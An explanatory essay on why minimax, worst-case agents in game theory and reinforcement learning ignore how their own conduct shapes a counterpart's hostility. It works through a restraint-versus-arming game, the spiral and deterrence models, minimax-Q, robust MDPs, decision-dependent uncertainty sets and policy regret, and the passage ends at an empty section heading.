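# Why worst-case (minimax) agents ignore how their own conduct shapes a counterpart's intentions

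## What a worst-case opponent model assumes

A worst-case agent, or minimax agent, chooses the option whose worst possible outcome is best. The rule comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. John von Neumann made it central to the subject in 1928, and it later became the dominant way to program computers to play chess. The agent has to know what the other side could do, but it doesn't need a view about what the other side wants.

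That simplification causes trouble when the other side's intentions are not fixed in advance. A state may turn hostile because a neighbour's army frightens it, and may calm down if the neighbour holds back. An agent that always plans for the worst opponent takes the hostility as given. It cannot treat such a change as a result of its own conduct, so it assigns no value to reassuring the other side. Whether this is a serious fault or a sensible precaution depends a good deal on who the other side is.

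### The minimax choice and the security level

Write U(a, b) for the agent's payoff, a number that stands for how good the result is, when the agent takes action a and the other side takes action b. For every a, the agent looks up the lowest payoff that any b could leave it with. It then picks the a for which that lowest payoff is highest. Lecture notes from UC Santa Barbara write the payoff it can count on as

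$$v = \max_a \min_b U(a,b)$$

and call v the security level: the payoff an agent can guarantee itself whatever the other side does. The agent may also randomise between its actions, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. The guarantee then concerns its expected payoff, as in the definition that Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*, give. Terms vary between authors. "Minimax" suits a count in losses, where the agent minimises a maximum. With payoffs it maximises a minimum, so Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Maxmin Strategies*, speak of a "maxmin" strategy and a "safety level".

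*Minmax and Maxmin*, a set of UBC lecture slides, lists two kinds of agent that would choose this way: a conservative agent that wants the best guarantee, and a paranoid agent that believes everyone is out to get it. The conservative agent may well think the other side is harmless but refuse to rely on that. Because both agents make the same choice, a counterpart who sees only the agent's moves cannot tell which kind it is facing.

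The rule fits zero-sum games exactly, because one side gains what the other loses. If the agent's payoff is U, the opponent's is −U, so an opponent pursuing its own interest will choose the b that makes U smallest, even without malice. An agent that expects the worst is therefore accurately predicting a competent player. By von Neumann's theorem, if both sides can randomise, the highest payoff the agent can guarantee itself equals the lowest payoff the opponent can hold it to. Against good play, no other strategy would earn the agent more than v.

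Even here, a worst-case player is guaranteed at least the result it planned for, but it gives up extra gains it could make against a flawed opponent. Albrecht and Stone (2018) recount in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* that researchers on games such as chess noticed early on that real players have biases and limited powers of calculation, and that a program with knowledge of these weaknesses could do better than minimax play.

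### General-sum games

In a general-sum game, one side's gain need not be the other's loss, so both can do well or badly together, as in trade, alliances and arms control. The formula for v still works because it doesn't use the opponent's payoffs, but the meaning of the minimum changes. A self-interested opponent no longer has an automatic reason to pick the b that hurts the agent most, because that b may hurt the opponent too. An agent that plans against that b as the likely move is therefore assuming that the opponent has a motive to harm it.

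In a passage of their 1944 book quoted in *Maximin equilibrium* (Ismail, 2014), von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern define what a player can secure on the explicit assumption that the opponent is "guided by the desire to inflict a loss". Ismail objects that such a player treats any game as if it were zero-sum and therefore ignores the opponent's preferences. He finds this too pessimistic outside zero-sum games, and notes that von Neumann and Morgenstern conceded several times that their approach could miss the other players' cooperative side.

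One of Ismail's examples shows how much players can lose through this pessimism. Two players, Alfa and Beta, have two actions each. By mixing them in the right proportions, Alfa can guarantee himself an average of 3 and Beta can guarantee herself an average of 4. Ismail then gives each player a third action, called "trick". A player who chooses trick gets 0 whatever the other does, and an opponent who plays one of the old actions against it gets slightly less than 0. Neither player has a reason to choose trick while they can average 3 and 4. But because Beta could choose it, the worst case for Alfa's old mixture is now slightly below 0, so his minimax choice is trick, which guarantees him 0. The same reasoning leads Beta to choose trick, and both players get 0.

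Ismail's remedy starts from an understanding between the players, explicit or not, about what each will play. Each then ignores any departure the other would not gain from. This brings back the 3 and the 4, provided that Alfa knows Beta's payoffs and can rely on her to pursue them. If she wanted to hurt him, he would be right to fear the trick again. The payoff table still fixes Beta's preferences, so nothing Alfa does can change them.

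Hostility is only one of the assumptions an agent can make about its counterpart. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues give the example of a predator that meets the same prey round after round. The predator could expect the prey to minimise the predator's reward, to act as a teammate, or to play its part in a Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone). A minimax predator makes the first assumption before it has met the prey.

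### Actions, intentions and responses

An action is what the counterpart does, and an intention is what it is trying to bring about. The same action can serve different intentions. A government may buy tanks because it plans an invasion or because it fears one. "Counterpart" is a better word than "opponent" for the other agent because it doesn't imply an enemy. Researchers who study learning agents usually say "opponent" for friend and foe alike, a habit that Albrecht and Stone trace to the field's early work on competitive games. Their survey covers models that predict another agent's next actions, assign it to a class such as "defensive" or "aggressive", or infer its goals and plans. A minimax calculation requires only a list of the counterpart's possible actions, with no model of its goals.

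In *War and Misperception*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1988) warns that states' intentions may be impossible to determine even after the fact, with all the records open. He also separates mistakes about a state's motives from mistakes about the situation it faces. Leaders whom another state has unpleasantly surprised usually conclude that they misread its motives, and Jervis thinks it worth exploring whether they more often misread its situation. If nobody can read intentions reliably, a rule that ignores a counterpart's intentions has a real advantage, though an agent may still be able to change intentions it cannot read.

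A fixed counterpart behaves the same way however the agent treats it. A responsive counterpart's later actions or aims depend on how the agent has treated it, either because it follows a rule for responding to the agent's moves or because it learns.

The standard example of such a rule is tit-for-tat, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns more in the round by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues report that it won Robert Axelrod's computer tournament for this game.

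Suppose an agent defects against tit-for-tat in every round. It gets the high payoff for exploiting a cooperator once, then the low payoff for mutual defection in every later round. From the second round on, tit-for-tat's moves are identical to those of a player that always defects. An agent that keeps only the recent record would find its suspicion of the counterpart confirmed, although its own defection caused those moves.

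Somewhat confusingly, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues class tit-for-tat as "stationary" because its rule never changes, even though the actions it produces do. A learning counterpart can change its rule too, so the best reply to it keeps changing while it adapts. Much of their survey is about this difficulty.

A minimax agent does expect its opponents to react. *Essentials of Game Theory*, by Kevin Leyton-Brown and Yoav Shoham, describes the case in which the maximin strategy is an agent's best choice, in a passage on Perlego's *maximin strategy* page. The agent must commit first, and the others observe its strategy and then choose their own to minimise its payoff. They adjust their strategies to the agent's, but their aim is the same whatever it chooses. Fixed hostility is the assumption that this wish to harm the agent does not depend on how the agent has treated them.

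### A game of restraint and arming

A small game shows the choice. The agent either restrains itself or arms, and the counterpart turns out to be benign or hostile. The numbers are the agent's payoffs.

| | Counterpart benign | Counterpart hostile |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent restrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **Agent arms** | 3 | 1 |

The worst result of restraint is 0 and the worst result of arming is 1, so the minimax agent arms, and its security level is 1. Only the hostile column affects the decision, so the agent would still arm if restraint towards a benign counterpart were worth 400 instead of 4.

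The payoffs follow the ranking in Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), which draws on Rousseau's story of the Stag Hunt. Hunters who all keep to their posts trap a stag and eat well. A hunter who chases a rabbit gets the rabbit, which he likes less, and leaves the others with nothing. For states, the best outcome is that all disarm. Next comes being armed while the others are not, then an arms competition with a high risk of war, and last being disarmed among armed neighbours. Jervis classifies the other side by its actions and the table above by its intentions, but the agent faces the same temptation. Everyone prefers mutual cooperation, but they can still fail to achieve it because each will cooperate only if he expects the others to. Jervis observes that when a hunter voices suspicion, the others become more afraid that he will defect, and so more likely to defect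 themselves.

Jervis found officials reasoning along these lines. In a British army memorandum of 1903, W. G. Nicholson considered whether Britain should build a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. If both powers built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no worse off than before. If only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. Nicholson concluded that it was better, on balance, to build. Jervis points out that Nicholson never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

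The cautious choice is sometimes clearly right. Jervis imagines a hunter who will starve if he does not eat that day. This man is likely to chase the rabbit even if he loves venison and trusts his companions, because for him the difference between a payoff of 0 and a payoff of 1 is survival. Jervis argues more generally that the potential damage from being exploited is the strongest force driving states into this kind of trap, and that states that can survive being cheated can wait to see what the other side does.

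### The spiral model and the deterrence model

Scholars of international politics have two accounts of how one side's conduct changes the other's, both going back to Jervis's 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. The MIT OpenCourseWare handout *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* compares them.

In the spiral model, one side threatens or punishes the other to protect itself, but this frightens or angers the other side and makes it more aggressive. The first side assumes it was too mild and threatens or punishes more, until a minor difference grows into confrontation or war.

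In the deterrence model, the other side takes a concession meant to improve its behaviour as evidence that pressure works, so it demands more. It may then dismiss a later, serious warning, go too far and start a war.

Scholars disagree about whether a spiral requires misperception. Van Evera, in *Three Types of Spirals*, reserves "spiral model" for conflicts driven by misperception. Where a state knows that its defences threaten others but sees no other way to be safe, he prefers the term "security dilemma" conflict. Jervis defines a security dilemma as a situation in which many of the means by which a state makes itself secure leave others less secure. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* instead presents that dilemma as the rational foundation of the spiral model. For an agent deciding whether to arm, the distinction matters mostly for the remedy, because better information might stop a spiral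 caused by errors but would do less to stop one in which both sides already understand the situation.

In both models the counterpart responds to arming, moving towards the table's hostile column in the spiral model and towards the benign column in the deterrence model. The minimax agent accepts neither account. It arms, as a believer in deterrence might, but does not expect its arms to discourage anyone.

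Which model applies depends on the counterpart. The MIT handout describes firmness as safest against an aggressor that knows it is one, because it will take any concession as weakness. Conciliation may be safer with an aggressor that does not see itself as one, but such states are hard to recognise from outside. According to Jervis's 1988 article, overestimating and underestimating hostility have both led to war.

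Glaser, in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, argues that analyses of strategy often overlook its effect on the adversary's basic goals and recommend the wrong kind of military policy as a result. He writes about states, but minimax planning builds the same omission into any agent. The agent loses nothing by this omission if its counterpart would have been hostile anyway. Otherwise, the loss depends on how much the agent's conduct changes the counterpart's aims, and in which direction.

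## The formal argument: where the counterpart's response disappears

The function h(a) gives the probability that the counterpart turns out hostile after the agent chooses conduct a. In the spiral model, h is higher after arming than after restraint, and in the deterrence model it is lower. Under fixed hostility, h is the same after arming as after restraint.

An agent that averages over the possible outcomes, weighting each by its probability, values conduct a at

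$$E(a) = (1-h(a))\,u(a,\text{benign}) + h(a)\,u(a,\text{hostile})$$

where u(a, benign) and u(a, hostile) are the two payoffs in a's row of the table of restraint and arming. The minimax agent values the same conduct at

$$M(a) = \min\{u(a,\text{benign}),\ u(a,\text{hostile})\}$$

The function h appears twice in E(a) and nowhere in M(a).

To get from E(a) to M(a), the agent first replaces h(a) with an unknown probability q that could be anything from 0 to 1, then assumes whichever q is worst. A weighted average of two numbers is lowest when all the weight falls on the smaller one, so the result is M(a). The counterpart's response disappears in the first step, because restraint and arming each had their own probability of hostility and now have the same range. Taking the worst value from that range cannot restore the difference.

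Suppose a strong spiral, with h(restrain) = 0.1 and h(arm) = 0.8. The expected payoff is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 0 = 3.6 for restraint and 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4 for arming. If we swap the two probabilities, so that arming makes hostility less likely than restraint does, the expected payoff of restraint falls to 0.8 and that of arming rises to 2.8. The minimax values are 0 for restraint and 1 for arming in both cases, so the agent arms regardless of how arming affects the chance of hostility.

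### The reassurance term

In the spiral case, restraint is worth 2.2 more than arming. To see where this comes from, hold the probability of hostility at 0.8, the level that goes with arming. Restraint would then be worth only 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, which is 0.6 less than arming. Now let the probability fall to 0.1, as it does when the agent restrains itself. This raises the value of restraint by 0.7 × 4 = 2.8. With R for restraint and A for arming, the whole calculation is

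$$E(R)-E(A) = \underbrace{(1-h(A))\,u(R,\text{benign}) + h(A)\,u(R,\text{hostile}) - E(A)}_{-0.6} + \underbrace{(h(A)-h(R))\,(u(R,\text{benign})-u(R,\text{hostile}))}_{+2.8}$$

The +2.8 is the reassurance term. It equals the fall in the probability of hostility times what a restrained agent gains when its counterpart is benign instead of hostile. An agent that treats that probability as fixed at 0.8 counts only the −0.6 and concludes that restraint is a mistake. In the deterrence case the term is negative, because restraint makes hostility more likely.

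The split depends on the starting level of hostility. If hostility stays at 0.1 instead, restraint leads by 0.8, and the effect of conduct accounts for the remaining 1.4. But an agent that is already arming, and judges the counterpart by what it sees, starts from a hostility of 0.8.

Restraint can be worthwhile even if it works less well than this. With h(arm) at 0.8, restraint is the better choice if it brings hostility below 0.65.

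### Pessimism and fixed hostility

An agent can miss the reassurance term without being a pessimist. Suppose an agent maximizes its expected payoff but believes the counterpart is hostile with probability 0.6, regardless of what the agent does. It values restraint at 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 and arming at 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8, so it arms. Making a minimax agent weigh outcomes by probability may therefore not change its choice if it still believes its conduct has no effect on the counterpart's intentions.

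Fictitious play, a learning rule from 1951, also makes the mistake of ignoring how a player's own conduct shapes the opponent's, though it does not assume the worst case. The player counts how often the opponent has taken each action, assumes that these frequencies are the opponent's permanent strategy, and plays the best reply to them (Zawadzki, Lipson and Leyton-Brown, 2008, *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms*).

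If such a player enters the arming game with an initial belief of 0.6, it arms, this provokes hostility in about eight rounds of ten, and its estimate climbs towards 0.8. If it starts at 0.3, it restrains itself, meets hostility in about one round of ten, and continues to restrain itself. In both cases the player ends up with an accurate estimate of the hostility it meets. But the player that arms can't discover that restraint would have lowered the figure, because its counts don't record which of its own actions preceded each response.

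A cautious agent can let the range of opponents it guards against depend on its own actions (a conduct-dependent uncertainty set), so it can be pessimistic without assuming that hostility is fixed.

### Reacting in action and reacting in aim

A game theorist might object that minimax already includes a reaction, since the most damaging b can depend on a. If the agent leaves its northern border open, the opponent in the calculation attacks from the north, and if the agent moves its troops there, the opponent attacks from the south.

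The opponent reacts to the agent only by changing its actions. The agent's restraint cannot change the opponent's aim, because the formula fixes what the opponent minimises.

For the same reason, the threat of losses cannot deter this opponent. Say the agent could add a retaliatory weapon to its other arms, at a reduction of 0.5 in its own payoff. The weapon would not soften an attack, but it would threaten the counterpart with losses large enough to lower the probability of hostility from 0.8 to 0.1. An averaging agent that is already armed would add it, since its expected payoff would rise from 1.4 to 2.3. The minimax agent would decline, because if the attack came anyway, the weapon would leave it with 0.5 instead of 1. It values ordinary arms only because they reduce the damage of an attack, raising its payoff from 0 to 1.

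The spiral model and the deterrence model both need h to move, so the calculation excludes both.

### Friendly signals

Suppose the counterpart invites inspectors to its bases, and that nine in ten benign counterparts would do this but only one in ten hostile ones. An averaging agent that began with a 0.6 probability that the counterpart is hostile lowers it to about 0.14. Restraint is now worth about 3.4 and arming about 2.7, so it restrains itself. The minimax agent still arms, because a hostile counterpart might also invite inspectors. It would switch to restraint only after a signal that no hostile counterpart could send.

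A minimax agent also wouldn't test the counterpart's intentions. Suppose a perfect test lowers its payoff by 0.1. The agent could restrain itself after a good result, for a payoff of 3.9, and arm after a bad one, for a payoff of 0.9. The worst case is 0.9, which is less than the 1 it can secure by arming without the test. An averaging agent with a belief of 0.6 would take the test, which raises its expected payoff from 1.8 to 2.1.

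A minimax agent also sees no benefit in a friendly gesture that requires a sacrifice. It judges the gesture by the worst case, in which the counterpart becomes no friendlier, so the sacrifice only lowers the agent's payoff.

### Repeated games

Repetition should help, because the agent can observe how the counterpart responds to its conduct. Zawadzki and colleagues point out that the best policy in a repeated game depends on how the learner's present actions affect the opponent's later behaviour. But a single opponent on a minimax agent's list of possible opponents can be enough to remove this advantage.

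Let the arming game last ten rounds, and let the agent allow for just two counterparts. The copier is benign in the first round, and from then on it is benign after restraint and hostile after arming. The attacker is hostile in every round. These are the agent's total payoffs:

| Agent's plan | Against the copier | Against the attacker | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always restrain** | 40 | 0 | 0 |
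| **Restrain first, then copy** | 40 | 9 | 9 |
| **Always arm** | 12 | 10 | 10 |

Always arming has the best worst case of the three. It does one point better against the attacker but 28 points worse against the copier. Policy regret measures this kind of shortfall because it counts how the opponent would have reacted to another course. If the agent removed the attacker from its list, the worst case for restraint would be 40, and even a minimax agent would choose restraint. While the attacker remains on the list, a minimax agent chooses always arming, even if the attacker's probability is one in a million.

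The agent could partly avoid this problem by arming in the first round and switching to restraint if the counterpart opened peacefully. This plan still secures 10 against the attacker, and it earns 35 against the copier. The minimax rule ranks it equal to always arming, so the rule allows the better plan but gives no reason to choose it.

Even this option disappears if the agent recalculates its worst case every round and allows for counterparts that open peacefully and attack later. With nine rounds left, arming throughout guarantees a payoff of 9, while one round of restraint followed by arming guarantees only 8. The agent therefore arms again, and makes the same comparison in the next round.

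### The minimax-Q update

The same step occurs inside a learning algorithm. Ordinary Q-learning keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a) of the long-run reward from taking action a in state (situation) s and acting well afterwards. Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, adapted this method to two-player games. His algorithm, minimax-Q, keeps an estimate Q(s, a, o) for every combination of state s, the agent's own action a and the opponent's action o.

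Suppose the agent plays a, the opponent plays o, and the agent receives a reward r and arrives in a new state s′. The algorithm then updates one entry:

$$Q(s,a,o) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a,o) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s')\,]$$

The learning rate α sets how far a new experience moves the old estimate. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. V(s′) is the value of being in the new state, and the algorithm calculates it as

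$$V(s') = \max_{\pi}\,\min_{o'}\,\sum_{a'} \pi(a')\,Q(s',a',o')$$

where π is the agent's mixed strategy.

The algorithm takes the actions, the reward and the new state from experience, but not the minimum over o′. To value the new state, it needs some assumption about what the opponent will do there. It could keep a record of what this opponent has usually done in that state, but instead it assumes the opponent will take the most damaging action.

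Suppose restraint leads to a calm state, in which the counterpart attacks in 10% of rounds, and arming leads to a tense state, in which it attacks in 80%. Each round's rewards come from the arming table, and γ is 0.9. For an averaging agent, restraint in a lasting calm is worth 3.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 36, and arming in lasting tension is worth 14. Once its estimates converge, Minimax-Q gives both states a value of 10, the discounted sum of the security level of 1 in every round. A Minimax-Q agent therefore has no reason to reassure the counterpart and bring about the calm state.

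Longer experience doesn't correct this, because the table records how much attacks hurt but not how rare they have become. The entry for an attack changes only when an attack happens, so a long peace leaves it unchanged.

Littman considered only opponents with "diametrically opposed goals". This allowed him to use one reward function for both players, but he acknowledged that it also made it impossible to consider cooperation. He tested the algorithm on a simple soccer game, where the assumption is correct. He later published a version called Foe-Q, which Zawadzki and colleagues identify as the same algorithm as the original.

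*Approximate State Abstraction for Markov Games* (Ishibashi, Abe and Iwasaki, 2025) describes minimax-Q as a standard way to compute equilibrium policies in zero-sum games of this type, and cites a proof that it converges to a Nash equilibrium under suitable conditions. In the paper's version, the opponent's policy comes from the same table as the agent's, with the maximum and minimum swapped. This is sound for a zero-sum game, but in a general-sum game it would attribute aims to the counterpart that the counterpart may not have.

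Extending the method to general-sum games proved hard. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, Littman recalls that he wanted to cover them in his original paper but couldn't work out anything concrete in time. After several more papers on the problem, he was still unsure that the general-sum setting can be "meaningfully solved".

### Robust Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process models a sequence of decisions. In each state the agent picks an action, and the process moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the old state and the action. If the environment includes a counterpart, its response to the agent's conduct is part of these transition probabilities, so an ordinary Markov decision process can represent h(a).

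The robust version is meant for an agent that doesn't know the probabilities. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, writes its problem as

$$\sup_{\pi}\ \inf_{P \in \mathcal{P}} R(\pi, P)$$

Here π is the agent's policy, P is a full set of transition probabilities, and R is the expected total reward, with later rewards discounted. The uncertainty set 𝒫 contains every P the agent considers plausible, such as all those close to an estimate from past data. "Sup" and "inf" mean roughly "maximum" and "minimum". The agent averages over chance events for any given P and assumes the worst only about which P is true. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) describes such a decision maker as "risk neutral but ambiguity averse".

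How much the counterpart's response affects the agent's choice depends on which probabilities of hostility the set includes. If the set includes every probability after either action, the agent again ranks actions by M(a). With a narrower set, the agent can still account for part of the response. Suppose the agent estimates from its data that the probability of hostility is between 0 and 0.2 after restraint, and between 0.7 and 0.9 after arming. The worst-case expected payoffs are then 3.2 for restraint and 1.2 for arming, so a robust agent chooses restraint.

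But the agent can only have such data if it has tried restraint. Grand-Clément suggests that the width of the set can depend on how many times the agent has observed each transition. An agent that has always armed may know the consequences of arming quite precisely but have no observations of restraint. Its range for restraint then runs from 0 to 1, with a worst case of 0, so it keeps arming and never collects the missing data. The agent also chose its set before it began to act, so later observations can't narrow the range.

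The usual way of building these sets removes more of the response. Most of the theory assumes rectangularity, which means that the adversary can pick the worst transition probabilities for each state without being constrained by its picks for other states. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) criticises this as potentially very conservative when the probabilities depend on shared underlying factors. A counterpart's intention is one such factor. If a neighbouring country negotiates honestly over trade, this is some evidence about how it will behave at the border. That evidence is lost under rectangularity, because the neighbour can be as friendly as possible over trade and still be as hostile as possible at the border.

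Researchers accept the assumption largely because it keeps the calculation manageable. For uncertainty sets in general, even finding the worst case of a single policy is NP-hard, meaning no known method stays fast as the problem grows. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes a compromise for a decision maker who believes the probabilities are related in some states but not in others.

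It also matters whether the adversary must stick to its choice. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, call this adversary "nature" and separate models in which its earlier choices bind it from models in which they do not. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) reproduces Iyengar's 2005 definitions, which make the same distinction. A static adversary uses the same unknown probabilities every time the agent takes a given action in a given state, while a dynamic adversary may choose different ones each time.

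In an example from Grand-Clément, an agent in a starting state chooses between two actions. One leads to a good state with a reward of 1, and the other leads to a bad state with no reward. The process then returns to the start. Nature has decided which action is the good one, and the agent doesn't know which.

If nature decides only once, the agent can choose at random the first time, see where it ends up, and choose correctly from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, this strategy has a value of about 4.29, compared with about 2.37 for choosing at random every time. If nature may decide afresh on each visit, the agent can't use the first result to predict the next, and it can guarantee no more than 2.37. Grand-Clément concludes that there is "no value in learning" in this case.

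Reassurance works only if the counterpart's disposition carries over from one meeting to the next. When a state's restraint calms its neighbour, the state benefits later only if the neighbour stays calm. If nature chooses afresh each time from the same set, it has no lasting disposition for the agent to influence.

### A guarantee, not a belief

Defenders of minimax can reply that the agent does not assume the counterpart is hostile. Littman presents the worst case as a measure of performance. A policy's results depend on the opponent, so he compares policies by how each would do against its toughest opponent. This favours a strategy that can force a draw against anyone over one that wins heavily against some opponents and loses heavily to others.

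Even so, a conservative agent and a paranoid one behave alike. Grand-Clément proves a version of this for rectangular sets that are also compact and convex (roughly, sets that include their boundary and have no gaps). For such sets, the best policy for a robust agent is also the best policy for an ordinary agent that is certain of one particular worst-case assignment of probabilities.

Still, the guarantee is sound. M(a) is at most E(a) for every function h, so an agent that arms can count on an expected payoff of at least 1, even if its arms are what made the counterpart hostile. In the spiral example it gets 1.4, although restraint would have brought 3.6.

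An averaging agent has no such protection against a mistake about h. If it believes that h(restrain) is 0.1 and the truth is 0.9, its restraint earns 0.4 instead of the 3.6 it expected. This mistake may be hard to avoid, since Jervis warns that intentions are difficult to determine. The agent can learn what restraint does only by trying it, which risks the payoff of 0.

Minimax gives the right answer when the counterpart's hostility is both fixed and likely. If it is fixed, the reassurance term is zero, and arming is better whenever the probability of hostility, h, is above one half. But if h were fixed at 0.1, restraint would still be better, by 3.6 to 2.8.

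The case for minimax is also strong when restraint risks ruin and arming prevents it, as with Jervis's starving hunter. If a large loss replaces the 0 in the table, the averaging agent arms once that loss exceeds 22, even though it counts the full reassurance effect. It weighs the size of the loss against its probability, so it can be cautious without ignoring h.

But arming doesn't always prevent ruin. Suppose that an agent facing a hostile counterpart loses 30 if it showed restraint and 20 if it armed, and that either loss would destroy it. A minimax agent still arms, because 20 is less than 30. With the spiral probabilities, arming is now worth −15.4 and restraint is worth 0.6. Arming reduces the agent's greatest possible loss by a third but makes its destruction eight times as likely.

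## Theories that count the counterpart's response

Two bodies of theory account for how the counterpart responds to the agent's conduct. Robust optimisation, the mathematics of planning for the worst case within a stated range, can let that range depend on what the agent does. The theory of regret compares how an agent did with how it could have done, and one version includes how the counterpart would have reacted if the agent had acted differently. Both require information that a minimax agent can do without. Robust optimisation requires a justified limit on how likely hostility is after restraint, and this version of regret requires limits on what the counterpart remembers and how it responds.

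### Conduct-dependent uncertainty sets

In ordinary robust optimisation, the planner fixes the uncertainty set before choosing anything. In *Optimization under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty*, Nohadani and Sharma (2016) study problems in which the planner's decisions change the set. For example, a doctor can order another test to narrow a diagnosis, and a government can strengthen certain roads before a disaster.

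Their worked example is a journey from A to B through a network of roads. Any road may turn out up to 50% longer than usual, but the adversary has only one full delay to hand out. It can spend all of it on one road or split it between several. The traveller may protect one road, at no charge, which caps the delay there at 10%. These are the lengths of three routes:

| Route | Usual length | Worst case, no protection | Worst case, longest road protected |
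|---|---|---|---|
| **A–C–B** | 95 | 127 | 113.8 |
| **A–E–C–B** | 95.3 | 127.3 | 108.1 |
| **A–E–F–G–H–B** | 97.4 | 110.15 | 109.15 |

Nohadani and Sharma give the usual lengths and the worst cases of 127, 110.15 and 108.1. The other three figures follow from the same road lengths and limits.

A traveller who expects no delays goes through C. One who plans for the worst and can't protect a road takes the long way round, which has a worst case of 110.15. If the traveller can protect a road, the best choice is to take A–E–C–B and protect its last road, which lowers the worst case to 108.1. Without protection, this route has the highest worst case in the table, so an ordinary robust planner would reject it. A minimax agent rejects restraint in the same way, because it assumes that restraint does nothing to calm the counterpart.

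Counting the counterpart's response makes planning computationally harder. Robust linear problems stay manageable when fixed linear limits define the uncertainty set. Nohadani and Sharma prove that the problem becomes NP-complete once the planner's decisions can move those limits, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows. Their proof translates a logic puzzle into a planning problem. The puzzle is to set each of many variables to true or false so that a long list of conditions is satisfied. Each condition becomes an uncertain quantity, and the planner's decisions set how low it can fall. The planner can guarantee the highest possible total only by satisfying every condition, so a fast way to plan would also solve the puzzle quickly.

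If the decisions that affect the set are all yes-or-no choices, Nohadani and Sharma can rewrite the problem in a form that standard software accepts. They offer no such method for decisions that vary by degree, like the size of an arms budget, or for plans that adapt as events unfold, and reassurance often involves both. The arming game has only two actions, so the agent can work out the worst case for each.

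### A cap on the probability of hostility

In the arming game, the agent is unsure of a probability rather than of lengths, as in the road network. Nohadani and Sharma describe earlier models in which decisions change probabilities. In one, the cost of an item stays uncertain until the planner produces it. Such models assume that the planner knows how each decision changes the odds. An agent that doesn't know this can assign each action a set of probability distributions and guard against the worst one in that set.

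For the arming game, a distribution is just a probability of hostility q. Let H(a) be the range of probabilities that the agent allows after conduct a. Its worst-case expected payoff is

$$W(a) = \min_{q \in H(a)} \big[(1-q)\,u(a,\text{benign}) + q\,u(a,\text{hostile})\big]$$

W(a) equals the expected payoff E(a) when H(a) contains only h(a), and the minimax value M(a) when H(a) includes every value from 0 to 1. Most real cases lie between these two.

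Hostility lowers the agent's payoff whichever action it takes, so the worst case for each action a is the highest probability of hostility in its range, the cap c(a). Restraint therefore guarantees an expected payoff of 4 × (1 − c(R)), and arming guarantees 3 − 2 × c(A).

Suppose arming may make hostility certain, so that c(A) is 1. Arming then guarantees 1, the old security level. Restraint guarantees more than 1 whenever its cap is below 0.75, so in those cases a worst-case planner should restrain. Even an agent that thinks hostility could follow restraint seven times in ten does better to restrain, because restraint guarantees 1.2.

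The threshold falls if the agent can also cap hostility after arming. In general, restraint has the better guarantee when c(R) is below (1 + 2 × c(A))/4. If the cap on hostility after arming is 0.1, the threshold is 0.3. So a planner with good evidence for the deterrence model will arm. If it could show that the retaliatory weapon holds the probability of hostility to 0.1, it would also buy that weapon, which a minimax agent turns down.

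Capping the probability of a feared possibility also limits how much it can affect the agent's choice. In the ten-round game, the minimax agent always armed because the counterpart might be the attacker, which is hostile in every round, instead of the copier, which answers restraint with restraint. If the agent caps the attacker's probability below about 0.97, restraining first and then copying the counterpart has a better guarantee than always arming.

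An agent can therefore be cautious without assuming fixed hostility, but its guarantee holds only if the cap is high enough. If the agent sets the cap too low, it can end up with less than arming would have secured, as can an averaging agent that is wrong about h. Nohadani and Sharma suggest estimating the effect of decisions on the set from data or from the context of the application. An engineer can do this by loading a strengthened bridge and measuring it, but a counterpart may behave well during the test and differently afterwards.

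### External regret and policy regret

An agent without a justified cap might try to learn the counterpart's response as it goes. Researchers usually judge such learners by their regret. Let $u_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$ be the agent's payoff in round t. It depends on all the agent's actions so far, because the counterpart may have reacted to any of them. Over T rounds, external regret is

$$\max_{a}\sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},a)\;-\;\sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$$

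and policy regret is

$$\max_{a}\sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(a,\dots,a)\;-\;\sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$$

Both formulas subtract what the agent earned from what the best fixed action would have earned, using expected values if the agent randomises. External regret changes the agent's action in each round but keeps its history as it was, so the counterpart's moves stay the same. Policy regret also changes the history, so the counterpart responds to the fixed action from the first round.

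An agent that arms for ten rounds against the copier earns 12, while constant restraint would have earned 40, so its policy regret is 28. External regret holds the copier's moves fixed at one benign and nine hostile. Against those moves, arming earns 12 and restraint earns 4, so the agent's external regret is 0 and it seems to have made no mistake.

An agent that always restrains itself against the copier also has an external regret of 0, because arming against ten benign moves would have earned it only 30 points. External regret therefore gives no reason to prefer earning 40 points to earning 12.

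Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, introduced policy regret for learners that see only the results of their own choices. They point out that the usual benchmark, external regret, describes an impossible situation in which the adversary reacts to the player's actual moves while the player makes different ones. They also show that a learner could exploit this benchmark by repeating an action that always provokes the adversary into giving every option the maximum loss in the next round. The learner's external regret would stay close to zero despite its heavy losses, because no other option would have done better.

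An agent whose arms have made its counterpart hostile can score well on external regret for the same reason.

### Long memories

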